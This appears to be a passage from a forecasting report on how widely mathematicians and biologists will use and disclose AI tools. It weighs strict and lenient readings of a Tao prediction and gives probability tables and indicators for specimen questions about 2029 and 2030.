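On the lenient reading, the forecast was right. For example, according to AI Beat, Tao was stuck on an inequality in a March 2026 paper on polynomial interpolation. AlphaEvolve confirmed the inequality numerically but offered no proof. ChatGPT Pro then identified it as a known type of approximation problem and proved it. It also used a theorem Tao had not known to supply an argument for another part of the paper. A human colleague who had contributed both arguments could reasonably expect to be a co-author. In September 2024,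 Tao had compared the best model to "a mediocre graduate student".

Several conditions of the strict reading are not met. GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten First Proof problems right in October, so a user who did not check would have accepted or cited some wrong proofs. Alpöge's proof passes verification in Lean, but CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician's commentary, estimates its length at roughly 250,000 pages and predicts that people will need a long time to satisfy themselves that it is correct. Outside mathematics, the original researchers rejected the agents' results in both machine-learning case studies by Kirgis and colleagues.

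People have already listed AI as an author. Jin and colleagues cite a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by "Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5" and a paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function whose only named author is Claude. Both came from Anthropic or its staff. Under the Leiden Declaration's convention, listing an AI as an author does not satisfy the strict reading.

Any numerical score also depends mainly on which reading is used. Forecasters often use the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Tao wrote that he expected the outcome but gave no probability. If "expect" meant 80%, he scores 0.04 on the lenient reading and 0.64 on the strict one. The lenient reading is fairer because it includes the conditions he attached about proper use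 and supporting tools.

### What could bend the curve

Price is unlikely to hold mathematicians back. According to OpenAI, as reported by the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, each result in its October release took, on average, as much computation as about three hours of thinking on its paid ChatGPT Pro plan. Access to the best models is a bigger obstacle, since the model that produced those results was not public. Funders are trying to widen access. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, describes a $15 million programme by the Simons Foundation, with Anthropic and OpenAI contributing money, tools and computing. Torres notes that these companies are also paying for the community standards that will govern their tools. Mathematicians could also lose access if companies or governments restrict strong models for safety reasons.

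Submission limits affect the measured share of AI-assisted papers more than they affect AI use. arXiv's cap of two papers a month falls hardest on people who write many papers, many of whom probably use AI. Suppose 30% of papers involve AI and the cap removes 5% of all papers, every one of them AI-assisted. The measured share falls to 25/95, or 26%, although nobody has stopped using AI. Papers can also move to other sites. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* reports that a new site, Hexagon, collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" that people still need to check and understand. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a Hexagon paper dated 29 October and numbered 601 for that month. If Hexagon numbers its papers in sequence, as arXiv does, it received at least 600 in October, which would be about 7% of arXiv's mathematics papers in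 September. A forecasting question that samples only arXiv would miss these papers.

Disclosure norms can change the measured share of papers that report using AI within weeks. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that, among 1.8 million engineering articles, 1.1% of those from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025 stated that AI had helped with the text. Most of these statements came from one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. Being asked clearly affects whether authors disclose AI use, so the share should rise in Springer's journals, where such statements are about to become compulsory. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) recommends that each paper include a section listing AI together with proof assistants and other mathematical software. If that became customary, mentioning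 AI would carry less stigma.

A norm could also reduce disclosure of AI use. In a guest post on Tao's blog, the number theorist Frank Calegari proposes that mathematicians judge every paper as if its authors had used AI, according to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*. If they did, authors would have little reason to disclose AI use, and counts of disclosure statements would fall.

A scandal over errors might damage adoption less than one would expect. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, and the public quarrel that followed was mostly about the company. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that the Fields medallists, in their declaration, accuse AI laboratories of rushing out solutions but grant that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study. arXiv's penalties likewise fall on individual authors, who can appeal, according to Maruccia in TechSpot. A serious scandal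 would more likely make people hide their use of AI than stop using it. The exception would be an error in a widely used result that Lean had accepted, because many mathematicians now rely on Lean to make AI proofs safe.

Better models are the strongest reason to expect AI use to rise, and the August counts predate several of them. ВЗГЛЯД reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and the GPT-6.2 models in November. On 26 October, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI announced a proof in every dimension of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a needle in a small space. The large number of papers also increases demand for AI. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told RMF24 that nobody can look through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the valuable ones.

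### Probabilities for the specimen questions

Both specimen questions count a paper only if its authors mention central AI use or admit it when the panel writes to them. If U is the true share of such papers, r the probability that the paper mentions the use, and q the probability that an author who did not mention it replies truthfully, the counted share is

U × [r + (1 − r) × q].

The answer is "yes" when this reaches 54.4%.

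| Papers that mention the use (r) | Replies from the rest (q) | True share needed for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 30% | 63% |
| 80% | 60% | 59% |

The question could therefore resolve "no" even if AI contributed to four in five mathematics papers. De Bie's 33 replies for 152 papers suggest that a 30% response rate would be good for an informal request, though a panel with a known purpose might do better.

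The probabilities in the next table are judgements made for this report, and they assume that a panel does the work and the question is not cancelled.

| True share of papers with central AI use | Mathematics, 2029 | Chance of "yes" | Biology, 2030 | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | 75% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 55–75% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Below 55% | 10% | about 0 | 40% | about 0 |

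For mathematics, the probability of "yes" is 0.75 × 90% + 0.15 × 35%, or about 73%. About 21% of proofs already showed signs of AI writing by August 2026, once the count by Huang and colleagues is corrected for missed cases, and the question will be judged on a sample from three years later. The question also counts help with any part of a proof, which makes "yes" more likely. One reason for doubt is that AI use varies between subfields. Numerical analysis, optimisation and partial differential equations supply 28% of papers with mathematics as their primary category, and their rates of substantive use were between 1.9% and 2.9%. Yet even if none of their papers counted, the question would resolve "yes" if 76% of the papers in other subfields did. The larger risk is that AI use becomes so ordinary that few authors mention it or answer when asked.

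For biology the same calculation gives 30%, even though the chance that AI is actually central to most articles is about 60%. An estimate from the expert panel gives a roughly similar result. If 30% of medical abstracts in 2030 name AI, and abstracts still name only 37% of the AI methods in the full text, then about 81% of articles use AI somewhere in their methods. If the share of abstracts is instead 17%, as the extrapolated Stanford trend suggests, the result is 46%. The specimen is narrower because the AI must have worked on a finding that the abstract reports, but broader because it counts general-purpose agents, which older counts of AI methods mostly leave out. Abrishami found that 17% of biology preprints in 2026 acknowledged using a language model, some of them only for writing. Journal articles in 2030 will mostly describe analyses from 2028 and 2029, so agents have about three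 years to become routine in laboratories.

### Readings that should change the forecast

The thresholds below are also judgements. Any one of these readings should move the probability by about 5 to 10 percentage points, and several in the same direction should move it by more.

| Reading | Raises the probability | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed substantive use across all mathematics preprints, February 2027 | Above 60% | Below 40% |
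| The same share in numerical analysis and partial differential equations, end of 2027 | Above 20% | Below 10% |
| AI statements in Springer's mathematics journals in the weeks after they become compulsory | The share doubles | Hardly any change |
| Authors of papers without a statement who reply to a survey | More than half | Fewer than a quarter |
| Biology preprints that acknowledge a language model for analysis, end of 2027 | Above 40% | Below 20% |
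| AI methods in the full text of biology articles from 2027 | Above 30% | Below 20% |

The February reading would help most in determining the ceiling, because by then the curve with a 100% ceiling reaches about 79% and the curve with a 40% ceiling reaches about 38%. If the result were near 40%, it would still be unclear whether adoption had slowed or authors had stopped disclosing AI use.

A sharp fall in AI statements would be the hardest result to interpret. If replies from authors showed that use was still rising, the fall should make the specimen question less likely to resolve "yes" but make it more likely that AI has become a standard tool. There is little sign of that so far. The use of AI in mathematics is still newsworthy enough that Quanta Magazine runs *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI.
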